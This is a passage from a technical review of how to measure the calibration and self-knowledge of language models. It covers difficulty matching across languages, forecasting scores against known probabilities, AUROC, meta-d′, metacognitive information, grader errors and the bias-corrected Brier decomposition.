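Choosing such questions comes close to selecting on the outcome, especially when the difficulty score comes from similar models. Seven of the ten models are versions of Qwen and make many of the same mistakes, so a score based on the other models partly reflects a Qwen model's own mistakes, even if it leaves out that model's answers. When Grimbly scored difficulty this way, accuracy on the hardest tenth of English questions was 16%, below the 25% expected from guessing. The AUROC there was 0.37, so the models tended to be more confident when they were wrong. In the hard-tail comparison, AUROC was 0.034 higher for the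 African languages than for English, but the gap fell to 0.006 when the difficulty score excluded the Qwen models.

The hard-tail result is also fragile. With the same ten models, removing 27 of the 479 usable questions was enough to eliminate the African lead. Eliminating the English lead at equal difficulty required removing 175.

The equal-difficulty comparison removes a different part of the gap. Just as pooling categories can inflate a forecaster's AUROC, a test of mixed difficulty gives a model credit for telling easy questions from hard ones. Comparing within groups of similar difficulty removes this advantage. Between 54% and 91% of the raw gap remains, depending on the difficulty score and how the analyst weights the ten groups, and all seven models still show a gap.

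Grimbly still does not conclude that confidence is less informative in African languages, because equal difficulty in English does not mean equal difficulty in Swahili. In the four easiest groups by leaderboard score, accuracy was 46 to 56 percentage points lower in the African languages than in English. In the hardest group, it was only one point lower. Across models and groups, the gap in AUROC had a correlation of 0.86 with the gap in accuracy, and it was near zero where the accuracies were equal. But those equal accuracies were close to chance, where confidence can hardly distinguish lucky guesses from unlucky ones. The data therefore contain almost no cases in which models are equally accurate in English and an African language, and accurate enough for confidence to be informative.

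The difficulty scores may be wrong in either direction. The leaderboard score may adjust too little, because the leaderboard models predict the tested models' errors less well (average rank correlation 0.62) than the tested models predict each other's (0.74). The other score may adjust too much because of the shared mistakes. Both scores measure difficulty in English, and across questions, accuracy in English correlates at only 0.35 with accuracy in the African languages.

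Translating the questions partly tests why the gap exists. Grimbly machine-translated the African-language questions back into English for the eight models below 32 billion parameters. Accuracy rose by 9 percentage points and AUROC by 0.06. At equal English difficulty, the gap was 0.14 with translation and 0.18 without it, so reading the African language accounts for about a quarter of the gap, though translation errors may hide a larger effect. In elementary mathematics, where most answer options are numbers, the raw gap is about half as large as on the whole test.

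The same pattern appears on AfriXNLI, where models judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. English leads by 0.206 in raw AUROC. The African languages do better by 0.097 in the hard-tail comparison, but most or all of the English lead remains at equal difficulty.

The raw gap between English and African languages can also widen while confidence improves in both. Qwen3's AUROC on African languages rises from 0.579 at 8 billion parameters to 0.631 at 32 billion, but its English AUROC rises more, from 0.766 to 0.878, so the gap grows from 0.187 to 0.247. Someone who looked only at the gap would think the larger model serves speakers of African languages worse.

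### Better calibration without more safe answers

To measure the practical effect of poor confidence estimates, Grimbly lets each model answer the questions it is most confident about first and stop before its error rate exceeds its overall error rate in English. On average, the models could answer only 7.6% of the African-language questions this way (95% interval 5.1% to 10.4%).

Low accuracy explains part of this. The 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 is right 82% of the time in English and 39% of the time in the African languages. If its confidence perfectly separated right from wrong answers, it could answer about 48 of every 100 questions in the African languages, 39 of them right and eight or nine wrong, without exceeding its English error rate of 18%. With its actual confidence, it can answer only 7. Across the seven models, perfect separation would let them answer 51% of questions,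 so low accuracy and imperfect separation each account for about half of the loss.

Recalibration doesn't let the models safely answer more questions. Grimbly fitted a logistic curve to each model's confidence in each language on half the questions, then applied it to the other half. The ECE in the African languages fell from 0.43 to about 0.05, but the share of questions the models could safely answer stayed at 7.5%. A higher original confidence always gives a higher recalibrated one, so the order in which the models answer the questions doesn't change.

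After recalibration, the English ECE was 0.07, slightly worse than the ECE for the African languages. But confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better in English, where the AUROC was 0.81, compared with 0.59 in the African languages on the same questions. These shares also depend on hindsight, since the analysis chose each cutoff after seeing which answers were right. A user would have to choose the cutoff using other questions and check the error rate on new ones.

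### Forecasts with known probabilities

Event forecasts raise the same problem, because analysts rarely know how predictable each event was. ForecastBench-Sim is an exception, since its replayed worlds give an estimate of each event's true probability, q. Lee and colleagues still scored every forecast against a single outcome in the June 2026 version, but the November version uses the excess Brier score, (f − q)², where f is the forecast probability.

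For the strategy game, they selected 750 questions with true probabilities between 5% and 95%. The average excess score of the 24 models was 0.141. Saying 50% every time would have scored 0.075, better than any model. The covariance decomposition, with true probabilities in place of outcomes, shows where the error comes from:

excess Brier score = squared bias + Var(f) + Var(q) − 2 Cov(f, q)

0.141 = 0.041 + 0.050 + 0.075 − 0.025

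Bias accounts for 29% of the total. The models' forecasts averaged 31%, while the true probabilities averaged 50%. Even without bias, the score would be 0.100, worse than the constant forecast, because the forecasts varied a lot but barely followed the true probabilities. The average forecast was 26% for events with a true probability of about 9%, and 38% for events with a true probability of about 91%.

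As in the strategy game, every model overestimated rare events in the city simulator. On 940 questions, the true probability was above zero and at most 5%. Their true probabilities averaged 1.5%, but the models' average forecasts ranged from 5% to 30%. More capable models tended to overestimate less. The size of the overestimate also depended on how the researchers asked the questions.

The Brier score hardly distinguishes between low forecasts for such events, because any forecast from 0 to 5% has an excess score of at most 0.0025. Lee and colleagues therefore use the excess logarithmic score, which is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true probability and the forecast, in bits. For an event with a 1.5% probability, a forecast of 5% has an excess score of 0.025 bits and a forecast of 20% has one of 0.24 bits.

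The table compares the researchers' main baseline, the rate of similar questions in other simulated worlds, with alternatives. The number in brackets is how many of the 24 models did better.

| Baseline | City, 5% to 95% (Brier) | City, rare (bits) | Strategy game, 5% to 95% (Brier) | Strategy game, rare (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 50%, or 5% for rare events | 0.120 (23) | 0.035 (0) | 0.075 (0) | 0.030 (0) |
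| One rate for the whole simulation | 0.079 (20) | 0.214 (20) | 0.075 (0) | 0.816 (24) |
| Rate of similar questions | 0.071 (17) | 0.124 (16) | 0.074 (0) | 0.268 (9) |
| Rate of similar questions within the selected set | 0.050 (5) | 0.005 (0) | 0.063 (0) | 0.008 (0) |

On rare events in the city simulator, 16 models beat a baseline that forecasts the average rate for similar questions. None beats that baseline when the average includes only questions from the rare set. The restricted baseline uses the fact that every event in the set has a probability of at most 5%, which the models were not told. A constant forecast of 5% has the same advantage.

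This selection also explains part of the models' overestimates. On rare events in the strategy game, the models' forecasts averaged 21%, while the rate of similar questions averaged 17% and the true probability averaged 2%. A forecaster who cannot identify rare events perfectly will mistake some of them for ordinary events and give them ordinary probabilities. A set that contains only rare events includes these overestimates but leaves out the events for which the same forecasts would have been right or too low.

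A perfect score may also be impossible, because the replays start from the full state of the simulated world, while the models get only a written report. But in a third simulation, of an epidemic, only 7 of the 24 models did better than a standard set of epidemic equations that used only numbers from the report. Most models could therefore have done better with the information they had.

### The cost of spreading true probabilities evenly

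For the strategy game, Lee and colleagues drew equal numbers of questions from five probability bands between 5% and 95%. The candidate events clustered near the ends of this range, so an even draw includes more questions from the middle. But it can lower the score of a forecaster who knows the usual rates but not how the researchers chose the questions.

Lee and colleagues show this with a simple case. Suppose the true probabilities of all candidate events have mean m, and the report contains no information about which events are more likely. The best forecast for every event is then m. For events drawn in their natural proportions, the expected excess scores are

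forecast m: Var(q)

forecast 0.5: Var(q) + (m − 0.5)²

Now the researchers select events so that the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1. These probabilities have a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 1/12, so the expected scores become

forecast m: 1/12 + (m − 0.5)²

forecast 0.5: 1/12

The informed forecaster now loses by exactly the margin it won by before. If the average candidate event has a 20% chance, it beats the constant 50% forecast by 0.09 in the natural mix and loses to it by 0.09 in the selected set. It also looks badly calibrated, because it assigns a 20% chance to events that now happen half the time.

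The cause is the same as with reweighting by outcome. High-probability events are more common in the selected set than among the candidates, so a forecast that was right for the candidates is too low for the selected set. Choosing questions by features the forecaster can see, such as question type or time until resolution, doesn't create this penalty, because a good forecaster can take those features into account.

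In the strategy game, the penalty was modest. Lee and colleagues reweighted the selected questions to match the candidates' mix of probability bands within each question type and time horizon. The average model score rose only from 0.141 to 0.143, and the ranking of models stayed almost the same. The score of the constant 50% forecast worsened from 0.075 to 0.096 but still beat every model's. Bias fell from 29% to 21% of the error. The selection therefore made the models look more biased than they were, but it doesn't explain their poor scores.

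### Matching on features known beforehand

A safer way to adjust accuracy is to change the mix of easy and hard questions. Suppose the calibrated model from the start of this section gives a confidence of 0.9 on easy questions and 0.6 on hard ones, and the analyst can tell easy from hard before seeing any answers. To lower the model's accuracy from 0.75 to 0.65, the analyst can make hard questions five-sixths of the set. The model is still right on 90% of easy questions and 60% of hard ones, so its ECE stays at 0. Reaching the same accuracy by reweighting right and wrong answers would raise the ECE to 0.088.

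More generally, suppose the model is calibrated within every category x of questions, and n(x, p) is the number of answers in that category with confidence p. If the weights w(x) depend only on the category, the weighted share of right answers at confidence p is

Σ w(x) n(x, p) p / Σ w(x) n(x, p) = p

so calibration survives any change in the mix. No mix of these easy and hard questions can bring the accuracy below 0.6, though. An accuracy of 0.5, which the outcome weights reached without trouble, is outside anything the data can show about this model.

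Changing the mix of easy and hard questions can still reveal miscalibration. A model that states 75% confidence on every question, and is right on 90% of easy questions and 60% of hard ones, has an ECE of 0 when half the questions are hard and 0.10 when five-sixths are. The higher ECE reflects a real weakness, since users who ask mostly hard questions would find the model overconfident.

Analysts should therefore match on features known before the outcome, such as topic, source, language, question type and time horizon. They should not match on whether the model was right, whether the event happened or how likely it turned out to be. They can also match on difficulty scores if the scores come from models unrelated to those being compared. The same caution applies to forecasting leaderboards that adjust for difficulty.

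Leaving out unreadable replies can also amount to selecting on the outcome. Grimbly compared a prompt that asked the models to state their confidence with one where confidence was calculated from token probabilities. In the African languages, accuracy was 33.4% with the first prompt and 35.4% with the second when unreadable replies counted as wrong. On questions where both prompts got a readable reply, the first prompt was more accurate by 0.8 percentage points.

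Matching on prior features usually leaves some difference in accuracy, which the analyst should report instead of forcing it to zero. Grimbly recommends reporting both the raw gap and a difficulty-adjusted gap, and naming the questions and difficulty score used for the adjustment. A Swahili speaker who uses one of these models faces the whole raw gap, whatever its cause. A developer who wants to close the gap also needs to know how much would remain if the questions were equally hard.

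## How can self-knowledge be measured when models differ in accuracy?

Analysts can use a measure that depends less on accuracy instead of matching the models' accuracy. Psychologists have developed several such measures, which aim to separate how often people are right from how well they know when they are right.

### AUROC for self-reports

The AUROC of self-reports doesn't depend on the share of right answers, because every comparison pairs a right answer with a wrong one. Suppose a model gives high confidence to 75% of its right answers and 12.5% of its wrong ones, and low confidence to the rest. In 66% of pairs, the right answer has higher confidence, and in 31% the two are tied. With ties counted as half, the AUROC is 0.81, whether the model is right 60% or 90% of the time.

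The AUROC also stays the same under any recalibration that preserves the order of the probabilities, so it doesn't measure calibration. Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, give the example of someone who states 100% for every right answer and 99% for every wrong one. The AUROC is a perfect 1. But if 60% of the answers are right, the ECE is 0.40, and anyone who relied on the answers given 99% would be wrong every time.

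A more accurate model can still have a higher AUROC without having better self-knowledge. Harder questions can lower the AUROC, as the comparison of African languages with English showed, and so can lucky guesses.

### Lucky guesses

Suppose two students take a ten-question test with four options per question. The first knows two answers and the second knows six. Both know exactly which answers they know, and they guess the rest. The first gets two of eight guesses right, and the second gets one of four. If they state high confidence when they know and low confidence when they guess, their AUROCs are 0.75 and 0.93. On a test with no options to guess from, both would have an AUROC of 1.

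*Measures of relative metacognitive accuracy are confounded with task performance* (Vuorre and Metcalfe, 2021) uses a similar example to explain a pattern in its data. In six experiments with four-option mathematics problems, students who got more answers right also had confidence that better separated right answers from wrong ones. Simulated students whose self-knowledge was unrelated to their mathematical knowledge showed a similar pattern if they could guess.

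The researchers then asked 100 people 120 trivia questions, some with two options and some with a blank box for typing an answer. They measured discrimination with the gamma correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, with 0 at chance level. Gamma averaged 0.78 for typed answers and 0.42 for two-option questions. It was also less correlated with performance for typed answers (a rank correlation of 0.15, against 0.28).

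The effect can be large for language models. The African-language study used four-option questions, and accuracy was 69% in English and 35% in the African languages. If the models had either known an answer or guessed blindly, about 15% of their right answers in English and 62% in the African languages would have been lucky guesses. Even perfect self-knowledge would then have given AUROCs of about 0.93 and 0.69. Real models often have partial knowledge, so these are only rough upper limits, but the difference between them is about as large as the gap the study measured.

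### d′, meta-d′ and their ratio

Signal detection theory offers a way to adjust for accuracy. Suppose a model has to decide whether film reviews are positive or negative. The theory assumes that each review gives the model some amount of evidence, which varies randomly around one average for negative reviews and a higher average for positive ones. The model answers "positive" when the evidence is above a threshold. The distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations, is d′ ("d prime"):

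d′ = z(H) − z(F)

H is the share of positive reviews that the model labels positive, and F is the share of negative reviews that it labels positive. The function z converts a share into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. If H is 84% and F is 16%, then d′ = z(H) − z(F) = 1 − (−1) = 2. A model with a lower threshold for answering "positive" might label 93% of positive reviews and 31% of negative ones positive. Its d′ is also 2, because it has the same evidence and only the threshold differs.

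An answer is more likely to be right when the evidence is far from the threshold, so an ideal rater bases its confidence on that distance. The value of d′ determines how well this confidence can separate right answers from wrong ones. The values below assume equal numbers of positive and negative reviews and a threshold halfway between the two groups' averages.

| d′ | Accuracy | AUROC of an ideal rater |
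|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.50 |
| 1 | 69% | 0.66 |
| 2 | 84% | 0.80 |
| 3 | 93% | 0.90 |

Each of these raters uses its evidence perfectly, so the differences in AUROC come only from how much evidence it has.

Meta-d′ is the d′ that an ideal rater would need to produce the observed confidence ratings. If a model has a d′ of 2 but an AUROC of only 0.66, its meta-d′ is about 1, and the ratio meta-d′/d′ is about 0.5. Fleming and Lau interpret a ratio of 0.7 as a loss of 30% of the evidence between the decision and the confidence rating. The ratio can exceed 1 if the rater learns something after deciding, and it is unstable when d′ is close to zero.

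*A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* (Rahnev, 2025) compares 17 measures on data from people and finds that all the traditional ones depend strongly on task performance, while the ratio depends on it only weakly.

Servajean and Servajean applied the ratio to GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508. The models judged whether a text was positive or negative, whether a sentence came from speech or writing, and whether a "the" had been deleted from a sentence. They rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 5, over at least 10,000 trials per task. The ratios ranged from about 0.65 to 0.90, so every model lost some of the evidence behind its answers when it rated its confidence.

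The AUROC mostly followed d′ (rank correlation 0.9). For GPT-5 and DeepSeek, the AUROC differed between tasks although the ratio did not clearly change. Mistral on speech and writing had a higher ratio than DeepSeek on positive and negative texts, but a lower AUROC, in line with its lower d′.

### Open questions have no d′

The ratio requires a task with two possible answers. Open questions such as "Who wrote *Middlemarch*?" don't divide into two types of item, so H and F are undefined.

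Some analysts avoid this problem by treating right answers as one type of item and wrong answers as the other, with high confidence as the response. If a model gives high confidence to 80% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones, d′ is 0.84 + 0.25 ≈ 1.1. But this d′ already measures how well confidence separates right from wrong answers, which is what meta-d′ is supposed to measure. Both come from the same table of confidence and correctness, so their ratio is close to 1 by construction.

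The first version of *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) used the ratio this way, but Cacioli later withdrew those results because the small differences between models had come from the shape of their confidence distributions. The ratio had a rank correlation of 0.95 with the relative spread of confidence among wrong and right answers.

The withdrawn results still appear in the literature. *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026), a review from July, repeats the claim that the AUROC and the ratio rank models in exactly opposite orders, and the advice to prefer models with a high ratio. *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models* (2026), which studies models compressed to use less memory, cites the early results on open questions as evidence that self-knowledge varies between subjects. Servajean and Servajean's results do not have the flaw that led to the withdrawal,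 because all their tasks had two options.

### Metacognitive information

For open questions, Cacioli replaced the ratio with a measure from Dayan (2023), in *Metacognitive Information Theory*. It asks how much an observer's uncertainty about whether an answer is right shrinks once the observer sees the confidence. Entropy measures this uncertainty in bits. If a share a of the answers is right, it is

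H(a) = −a log₂ a − (1 − a) log₂(1 − a)

which is 1 bit when half the answers are right and 0 when all of them are. The mutual information between confidence and correctness is the entropy before seeing the confidence minus the average entropy afterwards. Dividing it by the entropy before gives normalised metacognitive information, which runs from 0 (confidence reveals nothing) to 1 (confidence reveals exactly which answers are right).

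Take 100 answers from the model with an AUROC of 0.81, when it is right 60% of the time:

| | Right | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| High confidence | 45 | 5 | 90% |
| Low confidence | 15 | 35 | 30% |

entropy before = H(0.6) = 0.971

entropy after = 0.5 × H(0.9) + 0.5 × H(0.3) = 0.5 × 0.469 + 0.5 × 0.881 = 0.675

mutual information = 0.971 − 0.675 = 0.296

normalised metacognitive information = 0.296/0.971 = 0.30

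This is RES/UNC for the logarithmic score, and like the Brier version it still depends on the base rate. If the model were right 90% of the time, with the same distributions of confidence for right and wrong answers, the value would fall to 0.24, but the AUROC would stay at 0.81.

The measure also doesn't adjust for the evidence a model has. According to Dayan, the confidence of an ideal rater with a d′ of 1 carries 0.052 bits of information about correctness. The entropy at that accuracy is 0.89 bits, so the normalised value is only 0.06 even though the rater uses all its evidence. Dayan also proposes dividing by the information an ideal rater would have, which adjusts for the evidence but again requires a d′.

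The measure works for any kind of question and does not assume normal distributions. *Information-Theoretic Measures of Metacognitive Efficiency* (Fitousi, 2025) tested it on people who judged whether faces matched. But its value rises when the analyst uses more confidence levels, and chance patterns inflate it in small samples. It also doesn't account for which levels mean high or low confidence, so a model that was always confident when wrong and doubtful when right would get a perfect score of 1.

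### Four models and a faulty grader

Cacioli tested four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Llama-3 Base, Llama-3 Instruct (which is trained to follow instructions), Mistral-7B and Gemma-2. Each model answered 5,000 questions from TriviaQA and 3,000 from Natural Questions, another trivia set, at seven settings of temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words. This produced 224,000 answers in total. Cacioli measured confidence as the average log-probability of the words in each answer, sorted it into eight levels, and corrected for chance patterns by shuffling the data 2,000 times.

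The second version of the study reported these results for TriviaQA:

| Model | Accuracy | AUROC | Metacognitive information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 42.7% | 0.855 | 0.328 |
| Llama-3 Base | 42.8% | 0.839 | 0.292 |
| Llama-3 Instruct | 54.3% | 0.831 | 0.276 |
| Gemma-2 | 60.0% | 0.747 | 0.143 |

The less accurate a model was, the more informative its confidence was, and the same order held on Natural Questions. Cacioli suggested this may be because the errors an accurate model still makes are near misses that are hard to recognize.

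The pattern came largely from the grading. A program marked an answer right only if it matched an accepted answer exactly or very closely, so it tended to reject long answers that contained the right one. Its miss rate was 53% for one model and 26% for another. This rate is probably the share of rejected answers that were actually right. If 53% were instead the share of all right answers that the program missed on TriviaQA, even the least accurate model would have been right 91% of the time.

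*LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026), an earlier paper on three of these models, reported an overall miss rate of 30.1% based on human checks. Cacioli judged this harmless because a model gives the same wordy answers at every temperature. That defense is reasonable when comparing one model across temperatures, but it doesn't apply when comparing a wordy model with a brief one.

The third version of the main study, from July 2026, used a grader that also accepted answers containing the right one. Accuracy rose to 47.8% for Llama-3 Base, 58.4% for Llama-3 Instruct and 62.7% for Gemma-2. Mistral was no longer the least accurate model, and its confidence went from being the most informative to the third most informative. Metacognitive information ranged from 0.151 for Gemma-2 to 0.300 for Llama-3 Base. The models' order by AUROC did not change.

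The rank correlation between accuracy and metacognitive information weakened from −1.00 to −0.80 on TriviaQA and disappeared on Natural Questions. With four models, a correlation of −0.80 or stronger would occur by chance one time in six. Cacioli withdrew the claim that the two were inversely related.

Gemma-2's confidence was still the least informative on both datasets, and every model's confidence was still least informative on science and technology. Raising the temperature lowered accuracy but hardly changed metacognitive information, except for Llama-3 Base.

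The correction also strengthened the link between metacognitive information and the benefit of abstaining. Cacioli calculated how much higher each model's accuracy was on the most confident half of its answers than on all of them. Ranking the models by this gain gave the same order as ranking them by metacognitive information. The last column below shows the gain that perfect self-knowledge would bring.

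| Model | All answers | Most confident half | Gain (points) | Largest possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 Base | 47.8% | 74.0% | 26.3 | 47.8 |
| Llama-3 Instruct | 58.4% | 82.8% | 24.4 | 41.6 |
| Gemma-2 | 62.7% | 80.1% | 17.4 | 37.3 |

Llama-3 Instruct is less accurate than Gemma-2 overall but more accurate on its most confident half, so it is the better choice when a person can handle the other half. Cacioli argues that differences in accuracy don't drive the gains, because each gain compares a model with itself. But the largest possible gain depends on accuracy. Llama-3 Instruct achieved 59% of its maximum and Llama-3 Base 55%, which reverses their order by raw gain.

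These figures are still provisional because the new grader closed only about half the gap to human grading. When people checked 630 more answers from seven models, 18.4% of those the new grader had rejected were correct, and this rate differed between models by a factor of 2.4.

### Grading errors and the measured base rate

A grader that misses right answers lowers the measured base rate of self-reports. If it misses more of one model's right answers than of another's, it creates a difference between the models' measured base rates. Suppose two models are both right 60% of the time with an AUROC of 0.8, and the grader's misses are unrelated to confidence.

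| Right answers missed | Measured accuracy | Share of "wrong" answers that are right | Measured AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 54% | 13% | 0.76 |
| 40% | 36% | 38% | 0.69 |

If both models state an average confidence of 70%, each is overconfident by 10 points. Measured overconfidence would be 16 points for the first and 34 for the second.

The effects of grading errors are harder to predict when the errors are related to confidence. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) prove in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* that unrelated errors only pull the AUROC towards 0.5, while related ones can push it either way. For example, a confidence score might be high for short answers and low for long ones. Suppose half the answers on a test are right, and half of the right answers and half of the wrong ones are long. Length is then unrelated to correctness, so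 the true AUROC is 0.5. But if the grader marks every long answer wrong and grades the short ones correctly, the measured AUROC is 0.83.

The same thing happens with real graders. Santilli and colleagues compared eight confidence measures under seven automatic graders, on four datasets and four models. Answer length alone did about as well as proper confidence measures under graders that compare wording, but it came last when another language model did the grading. Something similar probably inflated Mistral's score in Cacioli's study. Its metacognitive information on history and politics fell from 0.308 to 0.192 after the correction, whereas removing errors unrelated to confidence should have raised it.

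Santilli and colleagues recommend using language models as graders because their grades matched human grades most closely on a set of 450 answers. But they warn that a model that both grades the answers and supplies the confidence scores may make related errors in both. Whatever the grader, people should check a sample of accepted and rejected answers from each model, because an error rate pooled across models can hide differences between them.

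Grading errors can be simple to correct. In Vuorre and Metcalfe's trivia experiment, the answer-matching program rejected 54 two-word answers that contained the right one, such as "Julia Child" for "Child", and the researchers marked them right by hand. Multiple-choice questions avoid nearly all such errors, but they let weaker models get more answers right by guessing.

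## How do the spread of stated confidence, binning and sample size distort calibration estimates?

A perfectly calibrated model almost never gets a calibration error of zero, even if the grading is perfect. In a small group of answers, the share that is correct differs from the true probability by chance, and both REL and ECE count this difference as miscalibration. The size of the error depends on how many different probabilities a model states, so one perfectly calibrated model can look several times worse than another.

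### Miscalibration from chance alone

Suppose a model gives ten events a probability of 0.8, and each really has an 80% chance of happening. There is only a 30% chance that exactly eight of them happen. Otherwise, the observed frequency differs from 0.8 and the model gets a positive REL.

In a group of n_k forecasts, the expected squared gap between the observed frequency and the correct probability p_k is p_k(1 − p_k)/n_k. REL weights each group by n_k/N, which cancels the n_k. For a calibrated model, therefore,

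expected REL = (1/N) × Σ p_k(1 − p_k)

The sum has one term for each distinct value the model states, however often the model states that value. For example, two calibrated models might each answer 100 questions. One states ten values, from 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.1, and the other states only 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95. Each model uses its values equally often.

| | Ten values | Three values |
|---|---|---|
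| Σ p(1 − p) | 1.675 | 0.2975 |
| Expected REL | 0.017 | 0.003 |
| Expected ECE | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| True RES | 0.083 | 0.004 |
| Average estimated RES | 0.097 | 0.006 |

The first model's REL is more than five times the second's, although both models have a true REL of zero. With 1,000 questions, the first model's expected REL would fall to a tenth, or 0.0017. Its ECE would fall only to about a third, or 0.03, because the ECE averages the gaps rather than their squares.

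Probabilities read from tokens are the extreme case, since nearly all of them are different. If every group contains a single answer, each group's observed frequency is 0 or 1. REL then equals the whole Brier score and RES equals UNC, whatever the model's real calibration. *Decompositions of the mean continuous ranked probability score* (Arnold, Walz and colleagues, 2023) shows the same failure for forecasts of quantities. Rainfall forecasts for Frankfurt Airport had an average score of 0.75, and a decomposition based on Murphy's idea attributed all of it to miscalibration. Three other methods attributed between 0.08 and 0.18 to miscalibration.

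### Correcting the estimates

The estimate of RES is usually too high as well, because chance makes the groups' frequencies look more different than they are. Its average error is Σ p_k(1 − p_k)/N minus UNC/N, which can be negative if a model uses few values and separates the cases well. For example, if a calibrated model states only 0.05 and 0.95, equally often, the sum is 0.095 and UNC is 0.25, so the estimate is slightly too low on average. The estimate of UNC is too low by UNC/N on average. The average errors in REL, RES and UNC cancel in the Brier score.

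The bias also makes recalibration look better than it is. Bröcker (2012), in *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts*, points out that the usual decomposition is too optimistic about the score a forecaster could reach by recalibrating, and recommends better estimators for the Brier and logarithmic scores. For example, the calibrated model with ten values has an expected Brier score of 0.168. Replacing each probability with the observed frequency in its group appears to improve the score to 0.151, but those frequencies would score 0.184 on new questions.

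Ferro and Fricker (2012), in *A bias-corrected decomposition of the Brier score*, propose estimates with smaller biases. Siegert (2013), in *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition*, writes out their formulas, which are equivalent to

C = (1/N) × Σ [n_k/(n_k − 1)] × ō_k(1 − ō_k)

corrected REL = REL − C

corrected RES = RES − C + ō(1 − ō)/(N − 1)

corrected UNC = ō(1 − ō) × N/(N − 1)

C estimates the part of REL that comes from chance. The earlier model gave 0.2 to 50 events, of which 30% happened, and 0.8 to another 50, of which 70% happened. Its C is 0.0043, so REL falls from 0.01 to 0.0057. The correction also lowers RES from 0.04 to 0.0382 and raises UNC from 0.25 to 0.2525, and REL − RES + UNC is still 0.22.

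Ferro and Fricker show that no decomposition can be completely unbiased. One difficulty is that a group with a single forecast adds chance error to REL, but one forecast isn't enough to estimate the size of that error, so the correction has to skip the group. Because token probabilities rarely repeat exactly, the correction does little for them unless the analyst bins them first.

The correction also doesn't remove the noise. Siegert simulated 100 sets of 250 forecasts with a true REL of 0.034. The usual estimate was too high by 0.0032 on average, and the corrected one was too low by 0.0012, which could be chance with only 100 sets. Across sets, both estimates had a standard deviation of 0.012. For the calibrated model with ten values and 100 questions, the corrected REL would average about zero but typically be off by around 0.008. It would often be negative, which a true REL can't be. Analysts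 who replace negative estimates with zero bring back some of the bias.

### Wide bins and narrow bins

Analysts can reduce chance error by using fewer, wider bins, but wide bins can hide real miscalibration. Suppose a model's stated confidence is 0.82 on 100 answers, of which 87 are right, and 0.98 on another 100, of which 93 are right. The model is underconfident by five points in the first group and overconfident by five points in the second. A single bin containing all 200 answers would show no miscalibration, because mean confidence and accuracy are both 90%.

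| | One bin (0.8 to 1) | Two bins |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0 | 0.05 |
| REL | 0 | 0.0025 |
| RES | 0 | 0.0009 |

In the single bin, the average confidence and the accuracy are both 0.90, so the errors cancel. The bin also averages out the difference in accuracy between the groups, so resolution (RES) is zero.

Splitting a bin cannot lower the measured ECE, because errors in opposite directions can cancel within a bin but not between bins. More bins therefore reveal more real miscalibration but also add more chance error, and a higher ECE doesn't show which increased. The ECE can't fall below the difference between average confidence and accuracy, which doesn't depend on the bins.

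Stephenson and colleagues suggest adding the two within-bin terms of the Brier score to RES. This generalized resolution changes less with the number of bins, and the decomposition adds up exactly. But the adjustment doesn't recover the hidden miscalibration. In the one-bin example, REL is still zero and generalized resolution is −0.0016, so the model's miscalibration counts as a lack of resolution.

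### Pooling adjacent violators

With small samples, even a slight change in the number of bins can alter a reliability diagram. Dimitriadis and colleagues plotted the same 86 statistically corrected rain forecasts for Niamey using 9, 10 and 11 equally wide bins, and the three diagrams looked drastically different.

Their isotonic regression method, called CORP, avoids this by letting the data determine the groups. It starts with a separate group for each distinct probability, in increasing order, and merges neighbors until the observed frequency never falls from one group to the next. For example, say a model gives ten answers each of five confidence levels:

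| Stated confidence | Right answers out of 10 | Observed frequency | After first merge | After second merge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.6 | 8 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| 0.7 | 6 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Accuracy falls from 0.80 to 0.60 between the second and third groups, so the algorithm merges them into one with an accuracy of 0.70. The fourth group's accuracy of 0.60 is below 0.70, so the algorithm merges that group too. The last column contains the recalibrated probabilities.

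The issued probabilities have a Brier score of 0.2140, the recalibrated ones score 0.1993, and always stating the overall accuracy of 66% scores 0.2244. The three terms are

miscalibration = 0.2140 − 0.1993 = 0.0147

discrimination = 0.2244 − 0.1993 = 0.0251

uncertainty = 0.2244

Murphy's formula, with one group per confidence level, gives a REL of 0.0200 and a RES of 0.0304. Both are 0.0053 higher than the corresponding CORP values, because Murphy's formula counts the dip in accuracy as real, while CORP treats it as noise.

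CORP gives every analyst the same result for the same data, and it works even if all the probabilities are different. In simulations by Dimitriadis and colleagues, it estimated the true frequencies more accurately than fixed bins or bins with equal counts at every sample size. But all the simulated forecasts were calibrated, so they met CORP's assumption that true frequencies never fall as stated probabilities rise. If a model really is less accurate at 0.8 than at 0.6, CORP will hide this, as it would for Yates's Analyst B.

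CORP's miscalibration term can't be negative, so it is also too high on average for a calibrated model. To show how much apparent miscalibration could be due to chance, Dimitriadis and colleagues simulate outcomes as if the stated probabilities were correct, redraw the diagram many times, and mark the range that contains 90% of the results. The same simulations show how large a miscalibration term to expect from a calibrated model with the same stated probabilities. This makes it fairer to compare models that use many values with models that use few. The method assumes that the questions are independent, which is wrong when several are about the same election.

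### Round numbers

Language models that state their confidence in words or numbers use very little of the scale. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models to answer 3,136 questions about general knowledge, school mathematics and common misconceptions, and to rate their confidence with a whole number from 0 to 100. Each model used only 15 to 28 of the 101 available numbers, and its three most common numbers made up 78% to 92% of its ratings.

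Gemini 3.1 Pro stated a confidence of 100 for 68% of its answers, and 79% of those were right. These answers account for about 0.14 of the model's ECE of 0.15. GPT-5.2 stated 95 most often, for 42% of its answers, and 85% of those were right.

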